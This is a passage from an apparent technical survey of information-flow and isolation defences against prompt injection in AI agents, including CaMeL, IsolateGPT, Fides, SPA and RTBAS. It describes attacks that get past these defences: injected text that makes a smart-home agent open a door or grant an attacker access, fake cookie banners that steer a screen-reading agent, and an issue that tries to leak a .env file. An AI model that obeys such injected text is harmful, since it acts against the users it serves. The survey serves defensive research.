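Someone also has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. Tallam and Miller expect this to lead to duplicated and inconsistent rules in companies with hundreds of tools. CaMeL's developers acknowledged this burden, and also the risk that users will stop reading approval requests if they receive too many. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, because each environment would have needed extensive policies. AgentDyn's designers had already tested it on the benchmark, where CaMeL completed no tasks with any model.

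### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

As Ji and colleagues describe it, IsolateGPT separates tools from each other by giving each one its own compartment, called a spoke, with a dedicated model. A central hub, which also contains a model, receives the user's request, makes a plan and assigns the steps to spokes. If a spoke tries to use a tool outside the plan, IsolateGPT treats the attempt as a possible attack.

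The spokes resemble separate programs on one computer, which cannot read each other's memory. But the hub has no comparable protection from the data it receives. In a simulated smart home, Ji and colleagues put a hostile instruction in a database and had the harness pass the retrieved text to the hub. The hub followed the instruction and opened the front door. This explains why attacks using poisoned databases succeeded much more often through IsolateGPT's planning model than through its tool models.

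The researchers also found that they could attack the system through its spokes. For plans with several steps, the hub creates an extra, anonymous spoke to handle intermediate work, and IsolateGPT does not check that spoke's permissions closely. When the homeowner asked the agent to read a message and then give a new guest access, hostile text from the first step entered the anonymous spoke's context. The spoke opened the door, and IsolateGPT did not flag the action.

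### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's planner can write its program in advance only if it can foresee the steps. Costa and colleagues give a definition that separates the tasks where this is possible. Let D be the set of states the outside world might be in when the task starts, such as different contents of a mailbox. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences, including the final reply, that would solve the task in state d. A task is data-independent if

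⋂_{d ∈ D} S(d) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence works in every possible state. Otherwise, it is data-dependent. A sequence can refer to a stored result by name, so sending `summary` is the same action whatever the summary contains.

Some data-independent tasks need no reader, such as forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague. Others, including the Project X request, need a reader to summarise text or extract a detail. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand:

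| Kind of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no reader needed | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent, reader needed | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

About a fifth of the 97 tasks are data-dependent. Many of these are in banking, where the agent often has to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

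Costa and colleagues illustrate data dependence with a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The correct actions depend on what the emails contain, so a planner that receives no information about their contents cannot determine whether to create an event. If the planner reads the emails, any of them can contain injected instructions.

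CaMeL can handle this case because its programs can contain conditions. The planner writes "if the reader finds a meeting request, create an event", and the interpreter follows that branch if the reader returns yes. Fides, the system Costa and colleagues built, passes only the yes or no to its planner. In both designs, an attacker can cause an unwanted calendar event by influencing the answer, but cannot make the agent do something else.

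A condition works only if the planner can list the possible actions beforehand. If a user asks an agent to complete everything on a to-do list, the list might include booking a flight, paying a plumber or canceling a subscription. The planner cannot write a branch for every task a list might contain. To complete the request, some model with access to tools has to follow instructions from the list, and if an outsider can add an item, that model may follow the outsider's instructions too. Strict separation cannot serve this user because it is designed to keep the planner from reading the list that the user wants the agent to follow.

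*AutoDojo*'s results are consistent with this limit. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL completed 14 of the 20 travel tasks, the same number as the undefended agent. On the 21 Slack tasks, where data dependence is much more common, the undefended agent completed 20 and CaMeL completed 9. Some of that loss may come from CaMeL's policies. The weaker GPT-4o-mini also did much worse with CaMeL in travel, so the model's difficulty writing the programs matters as well.

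AgentDojo scores can overstate what a separated planner can do. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a planner that could pass stored values to tools but had no reader and no way to inspect them. By their classification, it should have completed none of the travel tasks, yet it scored 43%. It had guessed some missing details correctly, and in other cases the benchmark's checks were incomplete or counted doing nothing as success.

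### The right tool with the wrong argument

CaMeL's fixed program provides control-flow integrity, so untrusted text cannot add tool calls to it. This does not protect the values passed to the program's existing calls. In another test in the simulated smart home, the owner asked an agent running CaMeL to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. The planner produced the correct plan, which was to read the message and then grant access. Ji and colleagues had added a line to the message telling the model to forget the earlier information and use an attacker's ID. The reader returned that ID, and the agent gave the attacker access.

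Ji and colleagues present this as a way to bypass CaMeL, but they describe only the two models and the fixed order of calls, and do not mention a data policy for the door tool. CaMeL's developers added data policies to stop this kind of attack. If a policy had limited the tool to IDs from trusted sources, the interpreter would have refused the call or asked the owner. The test therefore shows that fixing the order of calls is not enough, as CaMeL's developers had already argued, but not that the complete system fails.

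A data policy would not fully solve the owner's problem either. The daughter's real ID was in the same message as the false one, so both have the same source, and a policy that blocks one also blocks the other. CaMeL could ask the owner for approval, but the owner asked the agent to look up the ID and may not know which one is correct.

Users often name an action but leave at least one detail to be found in outside text, such as the amount and payee on a bill. *AutoDojo* classifies 36 of its 57 AgentDojo tasks this way. An attacker can exploit such a request without writing an instruction, by supplying a false invoice with the attacker's account number. The planner's program for paying it would still be correct.

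### Operating a computer through its screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking or typing. They normally look again after every action, because a menu may have opened or a banner may have covered a button. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to apply CaMeL to such agents without letting the planner see the screen.

The planner writes one program with branches for every situation it expects. At each step, a reader that can process images describes the screen. A second model call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch and clicks at coordinates the reader supplies. These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. Around half of each program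 consists of fallbacks that a given run does not use.

The researchers tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 24.4% undefended and 29.0% with the separation. But the separated agent got credit if any of three plans worked, and with one plan it scored about 22%. On the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed undefended, the separated version succeeded on 56.9% when any of five plans could count and 28.4% with one. A user would need some way to recognise the successful plan to benefit from the higher figures.

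The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of screen-reading model. With the same planning method and five attempts, three very different screen-reading models scored between 65.0% and 68.3% on one set of 60 tasks. The complete system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version that called the planner again at every step, as Fides does, used 29.6 times as many.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because on-screen actions are too vague for them. A policy for `send_email` can check the recipient, but a click at a given point might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. An attacker can exploit this through branch steering, the researchers' term for deceiving the model that reads untrusted text so that the interpreter takes a branch the attacker prefers.

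In one attack, researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's program included a routine for finding and closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. In another, they changed an advertisement's pixels so that the reader model returned the wrong coordinates. They tried comparing the reader model's answers with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm them. Versions of both attacks got past these checks, and adding the second model raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

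The attacker is still limited to actions the program already contains. Misusing a general routine takes one false answer from the model that reads untrusted text, but diverting a bank transfer might take several false answers that fit the plan.

### Requests that build on earlier ones

A planner that writes a program for each request cannot easily use information the agent gathered during the previous request. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a company called Acme and remember its details, then asks it on Tuesday to pay that invoice. If the harness puts the stored invoice into the planner's context, any instructions hidden in the invoice will reach the planner too. If the harness hides the invoice completely, nothing in the planner's context shows that there is an invoice to pay.

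SPA stores each result in three parts: a description, the value, and labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. The planner sees only the description, so it can write a program that retrieves the Acme invoice without reading the invoice itself. This protects the planner only if the description contains no text from the invoice. The value keeps its original labels when the program retrieves it. SEAgent's memory, by contrast, can lose the record of where a piece of text first came from.

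CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, but SPA checks the whole program before running it. SPA's planner writes in a language with only six kinds of step, so a verifier can trace every way one value could affect another, including through conditions. SPA rejects any program that would send secret data to the wrong place or let untrusted data control a sensitive action.

SPA calls the planner only once per request and never gives it the reason a program failed, because the planner could otherwise keep revising an unsafe program until the verifier accepted it. This restriction also prevents the planner from correcting ordinary mistakes. FORGE helped agents complete more airline tasks partly because it does give reasons for its refusals.

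Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on an extended version in which later requests use the results of earlier ones:

| | AgentDojo | Version with linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without label checks | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed with label checks | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Attack success with label checks | 0.0% | 0.2% |

When a needed earlier result was available, SPA retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without the label checks and 89.9% with them, so remembering results was not the main problem. Most of the loss came from programs that passed a tool's untrusted output to an action requiring trusted input. In the Acme example, if the payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers and the invoice came from an outside email, SPA will reject the program even when the invoice is genuine.

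## Tracking labels through an agent's steps

CaMeL and SPA label the values in a program that the planner writes before any of it runs. Most agents have no such program, because the model chooses each tool call after reading the previous result. Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks labels through this loop. At every step it computes labels for how secret and how trustworthy the model's context has become, and uses these labels to decide which tool calls to allow.

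### Combining labels

A system that tracks data needs a rule for labelling anything computed from several inputs. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the general form in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her labels have an order, in which ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁, so data may flow from a place with the first label to a place with the second. Any two labels also have a join, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. If a program computes z from x and y, then

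label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

A label in Fides has two parts. The integrity part is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. Only someone who may read both inputs may read the result, so the sets combine by intersection:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with named readers. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who has no right to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Each email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients. Once the agent has read both, the label on anything it writes allows these readers:

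{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in the set, so the agent cannot reply to him without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the set would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply without approval. If the agent also reads a public web page, the reply becomes untrusted, but the set of readers stays the same because anyone may read the page.

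A join keeps every existing restriction and may add more. The Multics processor followed the same rule when it kept the highest ring number of any code that could have influenced an address. Ring numbers can always be ranked, from 0 to 7, but two sets of permitted readers can't always be, because each may contain someone the other leaves out.

### Labels in the agent loop

Fides adds labels to each turn of the agent loop:

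1. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns a result, it attaches a label to the whole result or a separate label to each field, such as an email's sender, date and body.
3. The harness adds the result to the model's context and joins its label to the context's label.
4. The model chooses its next tool call. The call and all its arguments take the label of the whole context.
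5. The harness checks the call against a policy. If the call passes, the harness runs it and labels the result with the join of three things: the data the tool read, the call and the arguments.

Step 4 is conservative because a model's output doesn't show which parts of its context influenced it. If an assistant reads a stranger's email and then computes 2 + 2, Fides labels the answer untrusted. As long as the labels on the tool results are right, the answer's label may be stricter than necessary but never too lax.

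Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 5:

- A consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data to a set of recipients R may run only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people whom the data's label allows to read it.

Under the policy on recipients alone, a prompt injection in an attacker's email can still cause the agent to send a message, but only to people who may already read its contents. The policy on trusted calls lets restricted data go to new readers. No untrusted text could have influenced that decision, so the user is assumed to have intended it. A developer can require both policies for a tool or accept either one.

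A check on the labels of a call can miss data that the tool is about to read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that fetches a confidential legal packet and emails it to an outside lawyer in a single call. Before the call, the agent has read nothing secret, so its context is still public and the check passes. The tool has already sent the packet by the time the harness labels the result. To prevent this, the tool's developer must declare in advance the label of the data the tool will read, so that the harness can join that label to the context before the check. The paper's system, also called APPA and presented as an alternative to Fides, works this way.

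### Hiding results behind variables

Under these rules, an assistant that reads even one email from a stranger can take no further consequential action. Fides avoids this by storing restricted data in variables, as Willison's design does, but it uses the labels to decide what to hide. When a tool returns a result, Fides compares each part's label with the context's label. If adding a part would make the context more restricted, Fides stores that part with its label and shows the planner only a name such as `#search_emails-result-0.body#`. The planner still sees the rest, which might include the time the email arrived.

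The planner can use a hidden value in three ways:

- It can put the variable's name in a tool call. Just before the call runs, Fides replaces the name with the stored value, which keeps its own label. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument.
- It can send the variable to the reader model with a question. Fides stores the answer in a new variable, which takes the labels of everything the reader received. The planner can also restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no.
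- It can reveal the value. The text then enters the planner's context, and so does its label.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) groups Fides with CaMeL because both carry restrictions on data through the computation that follows. Unlike CaMeL, Fides calls its planner again after each result, so the planner can react to whatever it is allowed to see. The planner can also choose to read untrusted text, but it then loses access to some tools. Fides can therefore start on a to-do list that arrived by email, but the policy will stop it at any item that involves a payment.

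### The Project X request, step by step

Suppose the search for Project X returns two untrusted emails, a colleague's progress report and the attacker's message, each sent only to the user. The user and the colleague may read the first, and the user and the attacker may read the second, so the join of their labels is (U, {user}). Suppose also that the company directory is trusted and public, and that the policy lets the agent send an email if the call is trusted or if every recipient may read the contents.

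| Step | Context without hiding | Context with hiding |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | T, anyone | T, anyone |
| The search returns both emails | U, {user} | T, anyone; the emails are in variables |
| The assistant obtains a summary | U, {user}; the model writes the summary itself | T, anyone; the reader writes it into a variable labelled U, {user} |
| The assistant looks up the manager's address | U, {user} | T, anyone |
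| The assistant tries to email the manager | Blocked, because the call is untrusted and the manager may not read the contents | Allowed, because the call is trusted |
| The attacker's text asks for a private email to go outside the company | The model may fetch the email, but the policy blocks sending it | The planner never sees the text |

Without hiding, Fides blocks both the attack and the legitimate summary. Looking up the manager's address before searching would not help, because the harness labels the call to send the email based on everything in the context at that point. The summary could go out only if the manager had received every email the assistant read. An outsider could therefore block it by sending the user one message that mentions Project X.

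With hiding, the summary goes out because the decision to send it depends only on the user's request and the directory, and the policy requires only one of its two conditions to hold. A company that required both would block the summary here too, since the manager received neither email.

### Stopping AgentDojo's attacks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with an attack tailored to the agent's tools, which gives step-by-step instructions for using them. They compared Fides with a basic planner that reads every result directly, and ran each planner with and without policy checks.

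AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. They inferred who may read each item, and they labelled a field untrusted everywhere if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. For example, if one attack was in the body of an email, all email bodies became untrusted.

Each tool also had a policy. Sending an email or a Slack message required either a trusted call or permitted recipients. If the call was allowed only because the recipients were permitted, the message could not contain an untrusted link, because following a link can pass data to whoever runs the website. Payments, deletions and password changes required a trusted call. Adding people to a calendar event required both a trusted call and permitted recipients.

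With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against Fides, which could reveal a hidden email and continue. AgentDojo's defence, which withholds unneeded tools, let 20 through. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either planner. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged by hand to be mistakes or outside the policy's aims. For example, AgentDojo counted an attempt to invite an outsider to Slack as a success even though the policy had blocked it.

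The result confirms that the harness enforced the policy, but the labels made the test easier than real use. They came from the benchmark's list of attacks, so every field that an attack used was labelled untrusted. A company has no such list. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the subject lines but showed the amounts, because none of the attacks altered them. The planner judged one large payment suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could influence this decision through a field labelled trusted.

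### What the checks cost

Policy checks reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. The table shows completion rates without an attack for GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. The o1 model reasons at length before answering.

| Model and planner | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | No | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic | Yes | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
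| GPT-4o, Fides | No | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o, Fides | Yes | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, basic | No | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, basic | Yes | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, Fides | No | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| o1, Fides | Yes | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, the undefended GPT-4o agent completed 84% of tasks. With policy checks, the basic planner completed 42% and Fides 50%. With o1 and policy checks, they completed 44% and 61%. Hiding therefore recovers some of the task completion lost to the checks, and recovers more when the model handles variables well.

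Travel is the exception because many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, as long as no secret reaches the wrong person. The basic planner therefore loses little on Travel. Fides gains nothing from hiding data in these tasks, but it still has to work with variables, which GPT-4o did poorly.

Many of the other failures were intended, especially in banking, because the policy is meant to prevent instructions in a file from causing a payment. Some failures came from mistakes by the model. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channels, but GPT-4o fetched the full list anyway, which made the context untrusted for no benefit. In other tasks, it confused the names of its variables.

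### Attacks that remain

Fides is not designed to stop an attacker from altering text, so the manager can still receive a false report that Project X is late. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks similarly makes the agent recommend a particular hotel to the user. The altered text still carries an untrusted label, so an application could display a warning or refuse to show the text. But refusing to show untrusted text would also block every honest summary of an outsider's email.

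The test policies also allowed some actions in an untrusted context because those actions reveal nothing new. An attacker could make the agent add an event with no other participants to the user's calendar, or post a message to a Slack channel whose members could already read its contents.

A more serious gap is that the version Costa and colleagues tested checked only the label of each call, although the basic policy also requires the call's arguments to be trusted. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the payment call is trusted and passes, even if an attacker has changed the account number in the file. This relaxation lets Fides pay genuine bills, which SPA blocks when the payment tool requires a trusted account number. Fides can still require selected arguments to be trusted, such as the recipient of a message, while allowing untrusted text in the message itself.

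### Counting approvals instead of failures

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the people who built Fides, argues that completion rates make label tracking look worse than it is. The undefended agent used for comparison acts freely, whereas many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action. If an agent with labels asks only when a call breaks the policy, it may need less supervision than those products.

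They therefore counted approvals on AgentDojo. Their own agent, Prudentia, is a version of Fides whose planner is given the labels and the policies. It must state a plan before revealing a hidden value, and it can ask the user to accept a piece of untrusted data once instead of approving each call that follows from it. The table gives the results for GPT-5, a model from 2025.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
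|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and checks, without hiding | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Fides completed many more tasks unaided than the version without hiding. It still needed about as many approvals in total, partly because it finished more of the tasks that require them. Most of the reduction in approvals came from telling the planner about the rules.

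The improvement makes tasks more expensive. With GPT-4o, the average banking task cost 0.4 US cents for the agent with labels but no hiding, 1.5 cents for Fides and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs. They assumed that the user would approve every legitimate call and reject every call caused by an injection, so the experiment does not measure how people respond to approval requests.

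On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no injection diverted it. Injections diverted the undefended agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. The user tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading what strangers had written. Prudentia therefore replaced strangers' text with variables and left the website's own buttons and boxes visible. With every model, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent, because the injections no longer interfered.

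### Label tracking in Microsoft's products

In May 2026, Microsoft announced Fides as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) follows an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The attacker files a report containing an instruction to read `.env`, a settings file that often holds passwords, and to post its contents as a public comment. With hiding switched off, the labels change as follows:

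| Action | Label of the result | Context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read `.env` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Post a comment | | | Blocked, because the tool accepts only public data |
| Change a file in the project | | | Blocked, because the tool refuses untrusted contexts |

The developer can have Fides ask the user for approval instead of blocking the call. When hiding is on, as it is by default, the main model never sees the attacker's instruction, and a second model without tools processes the report.

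The Agent Framework version has simpler labels than the original. It has three secrecy levels (public, private, and a higher one for personal data and credentials) and no lists of named readers. Priya's and Marco's emails would both be private, so the labels could not show that Marco has no right to the sales figures.

A developer may also forget to label a tool. According to the announcement, the output of such a tool is treated as trusted and public, but Microsoft's product documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. The documented default fails closed only for integrity. If someone adds a tool that reads salary records and forgets to label it, Fides will treat the salaries as public, and the secrecy check will not stop the agent from posting them. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, unlabelled data would be private.

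Other Microsoft projects apply labels to tools that reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A server can put labels in the protocol's field for extra information, and older agents will ignore them. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server, which marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds has an untrusted, private context and may not post in public. This labeling rule is easy to apply, but if an employee pasted a customer's email into a private repository, the server would label the email trusted. SEAgent has a similar weakness because it labels each tool, not the source of each message.

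GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, also supports these labels through an experimental feature that users have to switch on. When Microsoft described it, the built-in policies covered only selected GitHub tools and no other MCP servers. For other services, Microsoft released a gateway, a program that runs between the agent and its tools and adds labels and policies. For each tool, a developer has to describe the format of the results, write a function that labels them, and choose or write a policy.

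The gateway can handle named readers. Its example policy for Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, looks up a channel's current members before the agent posts a message. The policy allows the message if the context is trusted or if every member may read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access. Those names give the user a better basis for deciding than a request for permission to send a message would alone.

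### Measurements on models from 2026

AgentDojo's standard attacks are a weak test of defences on current models. Kravchenko and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna without any defence on 160 of the benchmark's workspace cases, and it followed none of the injections, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Even an ineffective defence would therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate on those cases.

They instead used AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks in which attackers poison an agent's memory, take over its goals or steal data. They built two configurations from Agent Framework, one with only labels and checks and one that also hides untrusted results. They ran each with an ordinary system prompt and again with a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in data. The table gives tasks completed and attack success rates, with 120 runs per cell.

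| Model | System prompt | Labels and checks: completed / attacked | With hiding: completed / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordinary | 55.8% / 0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Encourages obedience | 60.8% / 25.0% | 24.2% / 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Ordinary | 72.5% / 0.8% | 65.8% / 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Encourages obedience | 74.2% / 30.0% | 74.2% / 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Ordinary | 70.8% / 0% | 40.0% / 0% |
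| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Encourages obedience | 64.2% / 30.8% | 53.3% / 18.3% |

A fixed check should give the same protection however obedient the model is, so the high success rates with the second prompt suggest that the policies left some routes uncovered. In the configuration without hiding, all 103 successful attacks with this prompt were memory attacks. The policy did not check text passing from the agent's memory into its reply to the user. With the ordinary prompt, the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks. Costa and colleagues also left replies unchecked, treating them as harmless and checking only tool calls.

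With hiding, two of the three models also completed many fewer tasks, whereas on AgentDojo hiding had helped the agents complete more tasks under policy checks. This may be because the checks blocked more on AgentDojo. They stopped the basic planner in most banking and Slack tasks there, which left many tasks that hiding could recover. Here, the planner without hiding could complete the memory tasks through the unchecked route.

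On a second benchmark of 20 office scenarios, attacks succeeded against the two configurations in 26% to 35% of runs. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the scenarios to test features of their own system, such as enforcing rules that a document be sent exactly once or that a contract be cleared before it goes out. The configurations taken from Agent Framework had no policies for these rules. The labels record where data came from and how secret it is, so enforcing a rule about the order or number of actions requires a separate record of what the agent has already done.

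## Label creep and finer tracking of influence

Fides labels each tool call with the combined restrictions of everything in the model's context. In a long task, this leads to label creep, in which restrictive labels build up until almost every action is forbidden. Several research groups have tried to reduce label creep by estimating which inputs influenced an output, so that the system can drop the other inputs' labels.

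### Why labels accumulate

In an ordinary program, taint tracking follows variables. If a program stores a stranger's email in `a` and today's date in `b`, then computes `c = b + 1`, the code shows that `c` does not depend on `a`, so the email's restrictions don't need to apply to `c`. A call to a language model contains no such lines of code. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the call as a boundary that existing program analyses cannot cross. Values go into a prompt written in ordinary language and come out as code, database queries or text.

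The model uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw on all the earlier ones and usually gives each of them at least a little weight. Any token in the context may therefore affect any later token. To be sure of covering every influence, a system must give the output the union of all the inputs' restrictions.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If each step has an independent 10% chance of bringing restricted data into the context, the chance that the context is restricted after n steps is

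1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The probability that the context has become restricted is 52% after 7 steps and 88% after 20. Once restricted, the context stays that way until someone clears it, even if the agent never uses the data again. Dividing the work among several agents changes how fast labels accumulate, because each agent can have its own context.

Some of these restrictions are unnecessary. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied model calls in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the values the programs inserted into their prompts had no visible effect on the output. Even a perfect tracker could therefore remove only about one label in eight on a single call of this kind. Finer tracking may help agents more, because an agent's context also holds results from earlier steps that the next step does not need.

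### Running the model again on less text

The safest way to drop a label is to remove the data that carries it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt x using the full set of documents C. Call this answer y.
2. The system considers each less restrictive label L′. It keeps only the documents that L′ permits, written C|L′, and measures how well the model would still predict y.
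3. It accepts L′ if U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ. Here U is a score that rises with the probability the model gives to y, and λ is a tolerance chosen in advance.
4. The application picks one of the accepted labels. The model writes a new answer from C|L′ alone, and the system returns that answer with the label L′.

For example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted source that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives about 8 million. The model first answers 8.4 million, and it can still predict that answer without the untrusted source. The system therefore has the model answer again from the trusted source and labels the new answer trusted.

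The second and third steps are estimates, and a hostile document might distort them. The fourth step limits the damage. If the search wrongly removes an important document, the new answer may be worse, but it cannot contain the removed text. The choice of label still depends on the removed documents, so a little information can leak. For example, a reader who receives a public answer can infer that the secret documents hardly changed it.

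This method could help with the Project X request if the company's mail server marks email from outside. The colleague's progress report would then be trusted and the attacker's email untrusted, so the system could drop the attacker's email and produce a trusted summary. An outsider could no longer block the summary by sending a message that mentions the project. But if the only progress report came from an outside contractor, the summary would need untrusted text. With only two levels of trust, the system would then keep the attacker's email too, because both messages would have the same label.

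Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on questions with 14 documents each. Every document had its own label, which gave 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. With Llama 2, an open model from 2023, the search found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. When asked which documents it had used, the smaller version of the model answered correctly for only 2% of questions, and the larger version for 13%.

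News articles were harder. When the search had all the relevant articles, the smaller model improved 57% of the labels that could be improved and the larger one 39%. In about a fifth of the cases where the models relaxed a label, they had dropped an article that the reference answer needed, so the new answer would lack that information but its label would still be correct.

The search needs another model call for each label it tests, and the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. With two levels, such as trusted and untrusted, it needs only a few calls.

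### Hiding text before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same protection to the agent loop but replaces the search with a single prediction. Before each step, a screener predicts which regions of the conversation the next message will depend on. The harness combines the labels of those regions and hides every region that the combined label does not permit. The model then chooses its next tool call using only the regions it can still see. If the call breaks the policy for that tool, the harness asks the user.

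Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second model that lists the relevant regions. The other has the agent draft a message, measures a small open model's attention to each region as it processes the draft, and passes the results to a trained classifier. The classifier was right 81% of the time on its test data.

The protection holds even when the screener makes mistakes. If the screener selects too many regions, the user gets unnecessary approval requests, and if it selects too few, the model may lack text it needs. An attacker gains little by using an injection to deceive the screener. If the screener marks the injection as relevant, the next call becomes untrusted, and if it marks the injection as irrelevant, the harness hides it unless another untrusted region has already made the call untrusted.

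The protection still depends on the original labels. RTBAS treats unlabelled regions as trusted and public, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. The protection did not cover one attack in the AgentDojo tests because it was in text written by the user, which the researchers had labelled trusted.

With GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy. In these tests, the harness refused any call that would have needed approval. Without attacks, the agent completed 10% fewer tasks with the model as screener and 7.4% fewer with the attention screener. On the Slack tasks, it completed only 22% and 33%, respectively. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an untrusted web page and act on it, so the untrusted label is correct and better tracking would not remove it.

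The researchers also wrote 37 tasks involving private data in shopping, payments and flight booking. Asking for approval every time led to unnecessary requests in 30% of them. RTBAS reduced this to 8% with the model as screener and 16% with the attention screener. In 11% of the tasks, instead of asking the user, both screeners hid private data that the agent needed.

RTBAS roughly doubles both the cost and the running time of an agent. An average banking task cost 1.5 US cents and took 4.4 seconds without protection. The model screener raised these to 3.2 cents and 9.7 seconds, and the attention screener to 2.8 cents and 8.7 seconds.

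### Measuring influence inside the model

Instead of removing text, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how strongly the output responds to it. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, makes small random changes to the embeddings of a passage's tokens. It then estimates how far the model's probabilities for the next token would move. For a passage T, the calculation starts from the matrix

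M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

J describes how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the passage, and W turns that state into a score for every possible next token. F describes how changes in the scores affect the probabilities. The measured influence is

GIF(T) = ½ log det(I + τM),

where I is the identity matrix and τ is the variance of the random changes. Štorek and colleagues prove that the true information flow, meaning the mutual information between the random change and the next token, is at most

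GIF(T) + o(τ) as τ → 0,

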